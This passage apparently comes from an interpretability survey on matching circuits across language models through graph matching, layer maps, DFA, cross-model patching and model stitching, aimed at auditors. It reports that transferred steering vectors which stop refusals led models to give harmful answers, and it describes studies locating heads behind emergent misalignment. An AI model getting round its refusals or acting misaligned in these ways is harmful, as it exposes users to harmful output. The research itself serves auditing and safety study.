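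Edges are the main difficulty. Every component in a transformer can influence every later one, so two models with the same architecture have identical wiring diagrams until the edges are weighted. In *C. elegans*, only 2.8% of possible chemical connections and 1.3% of electrical ones exist, and which ones exist is itself informative. In a transformer, the information lies in the edge weights, which depend on the prompts, the corruption and the performance measure. An auditor could calculate a separate set of edge weights for each type of prompt and look for one pairing that fits all of them. In the diamond, a second set might distinguish between pairings that fit the first equally well.

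Some components may not have a unique partner. The three name-mover heads in the IOI circuit do much the same job, and graph matching can't distinguish nodes that have the same connections. Forcing each one to have a partner would make some pairings arbitrary. As with the worm's neurons, it may be better to match classes of heads first, and then match individual heads only where repeated runs produce the same pairs.

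Matching can be informative even when the components' names already pair them, as with a base model and its fine-tuned version. Fishkind and colleagues (2018) matched weekly email networks from the energy company Enron. Accuracy was lower when they matched weeks on either side of a sudden change in who emailed whom, and the errors came largely from the employees involved in the change. Similarly, heads that the algorithm fails to pair with their earlier versions may show where fine-tuning changed the wiring.

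Auditors can measure the accuracy of the whole procedure before using it on two different models. They randomly renumber the heads within each layer of one model, extract a circuit from the original and another from the renumbered copy, using a different sample of prompts for each, and match the two circuits. Since they know which heads correspond, they can count the mistakes. If the method often fails on two copies of the same model, a poor match between different models is no evidence that their mechanisms differ.

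## Comparing models of different size or architecture

Every head can have exactly one partner when two models have the same shape, but if one model is larger, some of its components must be left unmatched. The Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters has 16 layers of 32 attention heads, and the one with 3 billion has 28 layers of 24 heads. Counting MLP blocks as well, the smaller model has 528 components and the larger has 700, so a one-to-one pairing leaves at least 172 of the larger model's components unmatched. Pairing layer by layer also leaves some of the smaller model's heads unmatched, because it has eight more heads per layer.

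A larger model may split the work of one head in a smaller model among several heads, combine the work of several heads into one, or do the same work at a different depth. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between circuit size and model size in Pythia models across four simple tasks. A comparison across sizes therefore needs a rule for which layers correspond and a way to match one component to several.

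### Which layers correspond

Three simple rules are in use. Suppose we want the partner of layer 8 in a 16-layer model, and the other model has 28 layers (numbered from zero, as before):

| Rule | Calculation | Partner of layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same layer number | 8 | 8 |
| Same relative depth | 8 × 28/16 | 14 |
| Same distance from the output | 8 + (28 − 16) | 20 |

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learned the correspondence from data instead. Their method, MATCHA, takes the final token's activations after every layer of a source model and predicts the activations at every layer of a target model. For target layer ℓ, the prediction is

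F(αℓ₁x₁ + αℓ₂x₂ + … + αℓₙxₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the activations at the source's n layers. The weights α are positive and sum to 1 for each target layer, so they show how much each source layer contributes. F translates from the source's features to the target's and is the same for all layers. A small attention network computes the weights from the source activations, which means that they can change from prompt to prompt.

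The researchers trained a separate map for each of 42 ordered pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 1,030 conversations per pair, and tested each map on 300 other prompts. The table shows how often the target model's true activation was closest to the map's prediction.

| Direction | Relative depth | MATCHA |
|---|---|---|
| Similar size | 0.727 | 0.833 |
| Larger to smaller | 0.757 | 0.847 |
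| Smaller to larger | 0.686 | 0.808 |

Both columns use the same kind of F and the same training, so the improvement comes from the layer map. The improvement was largest between model families. The learned maps mostly preserve the order of the layers and stay near the relative-depth line, but each target layer uses a band of source layers. Pairs that included Gemma had lower scores and blurrier maps.

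The bands could appear even if the larger model does not spread each computation over several layers. In the example, relative depth puts the partner of layer 9 at 15.75, which the rule rounds down to 15, so a blend of layers 15 and 16 would fit better. Neighbouring layers also hold much of the same information, since each one only adds to the residual stream, so averaging them may reduce error. Sudakov and colleagues found that keeping only the best source layer for each target layer worsened every retrieval score, but they imposed this limit on maps that had learned to use several layers.

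A better map between models helped much more with transferring steering vectors than with detecting hallucinations. To test hallucination detection, the researchers took a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's activations) for the target model and applied it to the source model's translated activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, MATCHA scored 0.693 from smaller to larger models, compared with 0.664 for relative depth. From larger to smaller models, the scores were 0.658 and 0.654, a difference within the variation between training runs. The researchers also transferred steering vectors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. With MATCHA, the model receiving the vector gave harmful answers far more often than with any of the other maps, on all three sets of test prompts.

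An auditor would mainly use such a map to narrow the search for matching heads. Graph matching could consider only pairs of heads whose layers have substantial weight in the map, rather than only pairs in the same layer. Maps that stayed fixed across prompts did worse than MATCHA, so it makes sense to estimate the weights on prompts that produce the behaviour being audited.

### Predicting a circuit in a larger model

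A layer map does not show which heads matter. Shao and colleagues tackle that problem with Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment (DFA), which uses a circuit from a small source model to predict one in a larger target model. It works as follows:

1. Score every head and MLP block in the source for its importance to a task, using attribution patching. The scores form a row of numbers, s.
2. Multiply s by a matrix W, which has one row per source component and one column per target component. The result, sW, gives every target component a score.
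3. Turn each score into a mask value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The whole mask is m = σ(sW).
4. Run the target on a corrupted prompt, but set each component's activation to m × (clean activation) + (1 − m) × (corrupted activation).
5. Measure how far the resulting output probabilities are from those on the clean prompt, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Add a penalty proportional to the average mask value, and adjust W to reduce the total.

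Without the penalty, W could set every mask value close to 1 and reproduce the whole model. After training, W stays fixed, and the predicted scores rank the target's components for any new task.

In an invented example, the source model has heads a and b, and the target model has heads x, y and z. The row of W for a is (1, 1, −1), and the row for b is (−1, −1, 1). If only a matters for a task, with s = (3, 0), then sW = (3, 3, −3) and the mask is about (0.95, 0.95, 0.05). The method has matched a to both x and y. If x's activation is 10 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, the mixed value is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6, which is close to the clean value. With the same two activations, z would get 2.4.

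Shao and colleagues keep a growing share of the top-ranked components and report the area under the faithfulness curve. An untrained W scores 0.25. A curve that stays at 0 until half the components are kept, then rises in a straight line to 1 when all are kept, has the same area, so 0.25 is best read as a floor. The table gives the results for Llama-3 1B to 3B. For the DFA column, W was trained on the five other tasks.

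| Task | Untrained W | Scrambled s | Permuted W | DFA | Direct attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Multiple choice | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Addition | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

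The scrambled control shuffles the source scores among the source's components after training. The permuted control shuffles W's columns, which assigns the predicted scores to the wrong target components. A fourth control used no training, linked each source layer to the two nearest target layers by relative depth, and scored 0.25 on every task. Relative depth indicates fairly well which layers have similar activations, but it can't be used to distinguish heads within a layer.

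### Translation or search?

W learns from the large target model's own behaviour, so it could find a good circuit there without using the small model's circuit. If W trains on a single task, s hardly changes, and W's 528 × 700 = 369,600 entries are more than enough to produce any mask for the target. Success on the training task is therefore weak evidence that the two circuits correspond.

Holding out the test task is a better check, though W could still learn a general-purpose mask of components that help with most tasks. The scrambled control tests for this, since a mask that ignored the source would perform just as well after the shuffling. DFA beat the control by 0.17 on addition and 0.24 on subtraction, so the source scores clearly matter there. On IOI the margin was only 0.03, and with two other ways of scoring the source's components it was 0.04 and zero.

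The arithmetic results also show less generalization than they seem to, because subtraction was still in the training set when addition was held out. Likewise, when one of the two sets of science questions was held out, the other was still in the training set. IOI is the task least like the others, and it has the smallest margin.

Scrambling also has a weakness, because it destroys both what is specific to one task and what the source scores for all tasks have in common, such as high scores for the same MLP blocks. A stricter control would give W the real source scores for a different task. If the predicted circuit worked just as well, W would be supplying a generic circuit, a possibility that none of the four controls tests.

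Shao and colleagues tested a more flexible version of DFA by replacing W with a small neural network. The average score rose from 0.38 to 0.50 when they trained and tested on the same task, but fell from 0.44 to 0.32 on held-out tasks. The extra capacity helped the method fit the target but did not help it translate information from the source.

### Why the "gold" circuit is not ground truth

Shao and colleagues call the circuit from direct attribution on the target "gold" and an upper bound, but DFA scored higher on four of the six tasks. On three of those four, direct attribution was a weak baseline, scoring only 0.25 to 0.28. The researchers suggest that attribution gives cleaner scores in smaller models and that DFA benefits from this. Size cannot fully explain the result, because direct attribution averaged 0.38 on the 3B Llama and 0.73 on the 8B one.

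*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives another reason to distrust any single reference circuit. When two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, were applied to the same task, their circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did, so agreement with a reference circuit may mostly measure whether two analyses used similar methods.

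The quality of the reference also affects the results for larger gaps. The next table covers the multiple-choice task and uses DFA's best result for each pair. The last column subtracts the untrained score from both DFA and direct attribution before dividing.

| Source and target | DFA | Direct attribution | Reported recovery | Recovery above untrained W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
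| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

DFA's own score hardly changed from 1B to 8B, but recovery halved because direct attribution worked twice as well on the larger target. The Qwen results are worse in absolute terms, barely above the floor. A difference in the number of components does not explain them, since the 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen models have 360 and 364. Shao and colleagues suggest that Qwen may organise its components differently or give noisier attribution scores. The multiple-choice test has only 50 questions, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be noise.

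The method can also miss a correspondence that exists, so a low DFA score is not evidence that two models use different mechanisms. Researchers had already found the same IOI circuit by hand in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. From small to medium, DFA scored 0.25 on IOI when W was trained on other tasks and 0.22 when it was trained on IOI itself, while direct attribution scored 1.42.

### Recurrence across size and architecture

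Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used path patching to look for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium. They found all the types of head known from GPT-2 small, but one type behaved differently. In the small model, the negative name movers attend to all the names and make the right answer less likely. In the medium model, head 19.1 attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and makes that name less likely, which helps the model answer correctly. It had the largest effect of any head on the logit difference. An auditor who matched these heads only because they suppress what they attend to would miss that they have opposite effects on the answer.

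Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through training as well as across sizes, using Pythia checkpoints that span 300 billion tokens. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of very different sizes, during or just before the models learned the IOI task. Individual heads later changed function, so a head's label at one checkpoint may not describe it at another, even within one training run. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, though the model could still do the task.

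To test whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the circuit depended on the expected type of head. For example, they compared the effect of disabling the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers with the effect of disabling all earlier heads' input. The expected heads' share of the effect was generally above 50% and did not shift dramatically during training. It was also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the main steps recur, but with a share of 50%, half the effect could still come through other heads. Some details also differed between models. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads, although the larger ones did. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms, and that all the Pythia models share an architecture and training setup.

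Models without attention, such as Mamba, provide a harder test. Mamba is a language model that carries a running summary, called a state, from token to token. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba with Pythia-160M, which was trained on the same dataset. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into features, and looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated best with each Pythia feature.

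The average best correlation between Pythia and Mamba features was 0.74. Between two Pythia models with different random seeds it was 0.76, and between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model it was 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore added little to the difference that retraining alone produces. Features at layer l of Pythia's 12 layers usually had their best match near layer 2l of Mamba's 24, as the relative-depth rule predicts. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those that respond to a single token, so the average is weaker evidence about complex concepts.

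For circuits, the evidence is qualitative. Like transformers, Mamba completes repeated sequences by storing what followed each token and looking it up later, but it stores this information with a convolution (a weighted sum over a few adjacent tokens) instead of a previous-token head. If A is followed by B, Mamba writes the link between them into its state at the token after B, one position later than might be expected. Matching Mamba to a transformer position by position would therefore miss the correspondence.

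More recent work finds similar circuits in independently trained model families. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a circuit in Qwen2.5 in which some heads identify the current context and induction heads use it to predict the next token. A smaller set of experiments gave largely the same results in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Qwen3. In each model, the researchers located the context heads with a functional test and then disabled them to check their effect. These results support the claim that the models share an algorithm, but not that their heads correspond one to one.

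A circuit can be much more concentrated in one model family than in another. In *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), disabling 1 to 6 components was enough to cause 80% of the possible damage to a circuit in Qwen2.5, whereas Pythia required 4 to 135. The paper attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which Qwen2.5's attention heads share some of their weights. But the two families also differ in training data and much else, so comparing them cannot establish the cause. Whatever the cause, pairing components one-to-one between a circuit of 6 and a circuit of 135 would leave nearly all of the larger circuit unmatched.

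### Recurrence across random seeds

If architecture and data fully determined a model's mechanisms, retraining it with a different random seed would reproduce every head, though perhaps in a different order within each layer. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*) tested this on 26 configurations of GPT-style models with 2 to 12 layers. They trained each of the smaller configurations 50 times and each 12-layer one five times. They then matched every head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run.

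In an 8-layer model, the average similarity fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. Models with more layers had a larger dip in the middle. When heads could match heads in any layer, most still matched at a similar depth, but the middle heads' matches often came from neighbouring layers. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was 40 to 80% of the way through the model. The S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small's IOI circuit are in that range, so they may be among the harder heads to match after retraining.

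Part of the dip may come from the measure. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble one another more, which makes a close match easier to find there even if no head has a true counterpart. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, but they measured it with CKA, a different measure, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models more stable with almost no loss in performance. A circuit's reproducibility can thus depend on a training choice that behavioural tests would hardly reveal.

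Similar attention heads can form at a more consistent time in training than location in the model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes that circuits can correspond in their function, position, timing during training, relations to other components, or geometry in the model's weights. He tracked heads that attend to the previous token across nine seeds of four Pythia sizes. These heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens in nearly every case, and the curves of their attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size. Their positions varied, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott measured only attention, so the heads may not all have the same effect on the output.

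*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports a similar mix in a small model trained with four seeds. The large-scale structure was much the same across all four, but a group of features for spacing went through one stage in only two of them.

Most of this evidence concerns simple skills such as copying a token or choosing a name, and much less of it concerns safety-relevant behaviour. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), earlier studies compared the mechanism for refusing harmful requests within one training run, or across models of different size, architecture or family, but never across repeated runs of the same data recipe. Without that comparison, an auditor who finds different refusal circuits in two models cannot tell how much of the difference a new random seed alone would have produced.

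## Testing a proposed match by swapping activations between models

Pairing components by shared names or by graph matching gives only a hypothesis, because components with the same name or wiring can still compute different functions, as the gates of the two XOR circuits did. A researcher can test a pairing directly by replacing one component's output with its partner's and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour.

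### Cross-model patching and the recovery ratio

Unlike ordinary activation patching, which runs one model on two prompts, cross-model patching runs different models on the same text and moves activations between them. Any effect therefore comes from a difference between the models.

Suppose two fine-tuned versions of one base model have both picked up a harmful habit, and head 21.1 seems to matter in both. Call one version the target and the other the donor. The auditor needs a score for the habit, such as how strongly a model prefers a harmful answer to a safe one, and measures it three times on the same text:

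1. Run the target unchanged. The score is S_target.
2. Run the target again, but replace the head's output at every token with the base model's output for that head. The score is S_base.
3. Do the same with the donor's output for that head. The score is S_donor.

The recovery ratio is

recovery = (S_donor − S_base) / (S_target − S_base)

S_base is the target's score with the base model's head inserted, not the base model's own score. The denominator therefore measures how much the target's own version of the head contributes to the habit. The numerator measures how much of that contribution the donor's version supplies.

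With invented numbers, let S_target be 0.50, S_base 0.10 and S_donor 0.42. Recovery is (0.42 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.8, so the donor's head restores 80% of the effect. Other values of S_donor, also invented, would mean different things:

- **0.12, a recovery of 0.05.** The donor's head does hardly more than the base model's. The two heads may have different jobs, or the donor's head may do the same job in a form that the target's later layers can't use.
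- **0.50, a recovery of 1.** The donor's head has the same effect on this score as the target's own, though it may produce that effect differently.
- **0.58, a recovery of 1.2.** The donor's head pushes harder than the target's own. This is not a better match than 1, and it is as far from the target's behaviour as 0.8 is.

In real experiments, swapping activations can change accuracy very little or a lot. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a base model had an accuracy of 36.3%. Inserting the fine-tuned model's values for one set of periodic features raised it only to 37.3%, so those features did not account for the fine-tuned model's improvement. Inserting its activations along the directions in which the two models differed most raised accuracy as high as 73.0%.

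Inserting one model's activations into another creates a combination that training never produced, and it can behave unlike either model. In one experiment from *Represented but misread* (2026), inserting a fine-tuned model's activations lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model itself scored −0.04. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this kind of disruption. It measures the effect of inserting another checkpoint's activations from an arithmetic problem with the opposite carry, then subtracts the effect of inserting that checkpoint's activations from the original problem. Disruption caused only by mixing models should affect both measurements and largely cancel.

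### Patching between a base model and its fine-tuned versions

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced the name cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They wanted to know why training on arithmetic makes a model better at entity tracking, a seemingly unrelated task. In their version, the prompt says what is in each of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and the model completes "Box F contains the". Llama-7B got 66% right. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, got 82%, and Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on conversations, got 67%.

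The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. When they kept the same 72 heads intact in each fine-tuned model and replaced the other heads with their averages, the circuit recovered 88 to 97% of that model's accuracy. Random circuits of the same size recovered almost nothing. Goat and FLoat also had their own larger circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original 72.

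Prakash and colleagues then inserted head outputs from Goat and FLoat into Llama-7B, one functional group at a time. The last group in the circuit, which attends to the correct object and fetches its value, raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models. An earlier group, which passes on the object's position, produced a substantial part of the gain. They concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced the existing mechanism without fundamentally changing it.

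The experiment is good evidence that the base model can use the fine-tuned heads' outputs. It is weaker evidence about where the improvement began, because a late head's output reflects every improvement upstream of it. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that patching activations locates the point where information starts to affect behaviour, which may be well after the weights that training changed.

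Whether a behaviour transfers also depends on what the researcher patches. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped the KV cache, which holds the information that attention reads from earlier tokens, between base and fine-tuned models. They tested 12 fine-tuned behaviours in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The base model generally took on behaviours such as always answering in German when it used the fine-tuned model's cache. These behaviours mostly disappeared from the fine-tuned model when it used the base model's cache.

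Skills such as extracting structured records mostly did not transfer. This doesn't contradict the entity-tracking result, because Prakash and colleagues replaced head outputs at the token where the answer forms, while Loos and Eberle let the target model process that token with its own weights. So a failed transfer through one kind of patch is weak evidence that two models do a task differently.

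Patching in both directions also helps, because it can show that activations are sufficient for a behaviour but not necessary. In Llama-3.1-8B, the fine-tuned model's cache was enough to make the base model reason step by step when told not to, but the fine-tuned model kept doing so without that cache.

### Do emergently misaligned models share heads?

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first demonstrated it with models trained to write insecure code. Later work found similar directions in the activations of separately fine-tuned models, but that does not show that the same heads produce the behaviour in each model. In October 2026, Haseeb and Tahir used cross-model patching to test whether they do in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*

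They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. On 168 prompts outside the training subjects, the three models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. Another language model judged the answers, and an answer counted only if it was both misaligned and coherent.

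Misalignment shows up over a whole answer, so the logit of a single token is a poor measure of it. Haseeb and Tahir instead traced heads by their effect on a direction in the residual stream:

1. Take 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. Run the fine-tuned model on both answers and average its activations over the tokens of each.
2. Subtract the aligned average from the misaligned one, then average the differences over the 50 prompts. This gives a direction that points from aligned answers towards misaligned ones.
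3. Insert one head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model while it reads the prompt. Measure how far the residual stream at layer 23 turns towards the direction.
4. Repeat for all 368 heads in the layers before layer 23, and rank them.

Heads 18.3, 21.1 and 21.4 were in the top five for all three models. Three random sets of five heads from 368 would share about 0.001 heads on average. Even if the sets were drawn only from layers 17 to 22, where all the top heads are, they would share only about 0.014.

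Chance therefore does not explain the overlap, but some uninteresting causes might. All three models inherited their heads from one base model and were trained with the same random seed. The three directions also came from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model. Sharing these texts could partly explain why the directions are alike, and similar directions would favour the same heads. Ranking the heads of a harmlessly fine-tuned model in the same way would show whether the same heads stand out after any fine-tuning.

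#### Reverting the heads

The next experiment checked whether the selected heads affect what the models write. For each model, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its own top five heads with the base model's and generated 16 answers to each of nine test prompts. They compared the result with that of replacing ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the top five. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

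| Fine-tuned on | Unchanged | Top five heads reverted | Random heads reverted (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Each model gave fewer misaligned answers with the selected heads reverted than with any of the ten random sets reverted, and coherence did not fall. The effect was weakest in the medical model, which still gave more than half as many misaligned answers as before. In that model, the selected heads' advantage over the random sets was 10.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2).

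The random sets rule out the possibility that reverting any five heads at those depths would have the same effect. They are less useful for ruling out the possibility that reverting any five heads with similarly large changes would. The researchers chose heads whose outputs fine-tuning had changed in a relevant way, but it may have barely changed the random heads. A stricter control would use other heads whose outputs had changed by a similar amount.

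This experiment also reverted five heads in each model, only three of which are shared, so it doesn't show how much of the misaligned writing comes from the shared heads.

#### Transferring the shared heads

Haseeb and Tahir tested the three shared heads by moving their outputs between the fine-tuned models and calculating the recovery ratio. The score was how much the model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to a fixed aligned one, measured by average log-probability per token. The final column below gives the ratio of the average changes in score, whereas the paper averages the ratios for each prompt.

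| Donor and target | S_target | S_base | S_donor | Average of the ratios | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical to finance | 0.013 | −0.107 | −0.037 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Medical to sports | −0.022 | −0.122 | −0.041 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Finance to medical | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.008 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Finance to sports | −0.022 | −0.122 | −0.013 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Sports to medical | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.011 | 1.19 | 0.96 |
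| Sports to finance | 0.013 | −0.107 | 0.004 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Most of the ratios are close to 1. Only the transfer from medical to finance has a 95% interval (0.42 to 0.81) that excludes 1. The highest ratio, 1.19, is largely due to prompts on which the target's heads had little effect. On one prompt, reverting the medical model's heads changed the score by only about 0.02, and the sports model's heads produced a ratio of 2.73. Haseeb and Tahir excluded cases where the denominator was 0.01 or less, but a denominator of 0.02 can still inflate an average over nine prompts.

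A high ratio also doesn't mean the heads promote misalignment. On another prompt, reverting the shared heads made all three models prefer the misaligned answer more, so the heads had been reducing that preference. The donors still reproduced part of that effect or overshot it, and the ratios were positive.

Reverting the three heads changed the average score by only 0.06 to 0.12, while fine-tuning had shifted it by about 0.29 on a separate set of ten prompts. A recovery near 1 therefore means that a donor's heads can supply nearly all of the three heads' fairly small contribution.

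There is good evidence that these heads are partly interchangeable in models descended from this base. The evidence does not cover other base models or new training runs, since the researchers trained each version only once. Repeating the training would be useful because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to minor properties of the data, including answer length. The transfers also used only fixed answers and misaligned donors. Using a benign donor would show whether the heads carry something specific to misalignment, and letting the patched models write freely would show whether the swaps affect behaviour.

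Loos and Eberle measured free writing, but they swapped whole caches, not single heads. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model gave none on its own, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout. Much of the effect came from a few positions, such as the last token of the prompt. If the same heads read from these positions in new training runs, an auditor could check those heads first.

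### Models with no shared coordinates

The fine-tuned models could exchange activations directly because they had inherited the same coordinates. In separately trained models, the third number in one residual stream has no particular relation to the third number in another, and the streams may have different lengths, so the donor's activations need translating first.

The usual translation is a learned linear map. A researcher runs both models on the same neutral texts, records their activations, and fits a matrix M and an offset b so that

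h_B ≈ M h_A + b

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same text. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels: (M h₁ + b) − (M h₂ + b) = M(h₁ − h₂). Multiplying model A's steering vector by M therefore gives a candidate steering vector for model B.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) found steering vectors in a small model and used them in a larger one. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) also transferred steering vectors between models with learned maps. According to Sadeghi and Becker's *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), these studies used affine maps (a matrix plus an offset) and autoencoders, and worked across model sizes and families.

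Sadeghi and Becker used such maps to transfer probes and steering vectors between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts and tested them on truthfulness and sentiment. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. A transferred steering vector kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the target's own vector, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the test texts less well than neutral text. Still, an auditor who can read the same concept in two models should not assume that changing it will have the same effect in both.

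A similar map could test a proposed pair of heads. The auditor would take the difference between the donor head's outputs on a clean and a corrupted prompt, multiply it by M, and add the result to the target's corrupted run at the partner head's position. The recovery ratio still applies if S_base is the target's corrupted score and S_target is its score after restoring the partner head's own clean output. A true match would still score low if the map were poor.

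### Model stitching

Model stitching tests a whole layer at once. A researcher takes the early layers of one model and the late layers of another, freezes both, and trains a small connecting layer between them. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) developed this as a way to compare networks, building on a 2015 method by Lenc and Vedaldi. It measures the stitching penalty, the increase in error compared with the model that supplied the late layers. A small penalty means the late layers can use the other model's activations after a simple transformation.

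Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, applied it to pairs of language models from the same family. They trained the map to match activations, not to predict the next token. The table gives each model's next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Early layers from | Late layers from | Loss of the first model | Loss of the second model | Loss of the stitched model |
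|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

The GPT-2 hybrid performed almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small, so the larger model's late layers could use the smaller model's activations but didn't improve on its performance. The other two hybrids were worse than either of the models they combined. An average over all text can also hide large differences between behaviours. When Chen and colleagues transferred steering vectors that change the language of Gemma's answers, the vectors for some languages transferred well and others hardly at all.

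Stitching is a coarse test for circuit matching. The early layers pass on everything they have computed, so a successful stitch does not show which heads correspond.

### Can a flexible enough map match anything?

A learned map might itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme version of this problem for causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. To run the test, a researcher transforms a layer's activations with a learned, reversible map and swaps some of the transformed values between two inputs. The algorithm passes if the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

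The theorem shows that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm passes the test for every network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, for any required output, each layer has an activation that produces it. Such a map can then recover the input from the activation, calculate the algorithm's answer, and return an activation that makes the network give that answer.

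In their experiments on the IOI task, the algorithm passed almost perfectly even in untrained Pythia models with random weights when the map was a flexible neural network. The theorem concerns matching a network to an algorithm, but matching two networks carries the same risk, because the map between them could also compute what the target network needs.

Work on stitching gives direct evidence of this, even with simple maps. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that small image classifiers could reach high accuracy when stitched together at layers far apart in depth. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) cite work in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* in which networks trained to use different visual cues were still stitched together successfully.

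#### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps on the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the match improved roughly as the model got better at IOI, and only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match. A stricter option is an orthogonal map, which can rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them. Stricter maps don't always perform worse. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), orthogonal maps transferred steering vectors to a Llama model better than ordinary linear regression did.

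The map's training objective also matters. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that maps trained on task performance, called stitches, can send the second network activations far outside its normal range. These maps also failed to identify which layers correspond in networks of the same architecture. A map trained to match activations has less freedom to solve the task itself.

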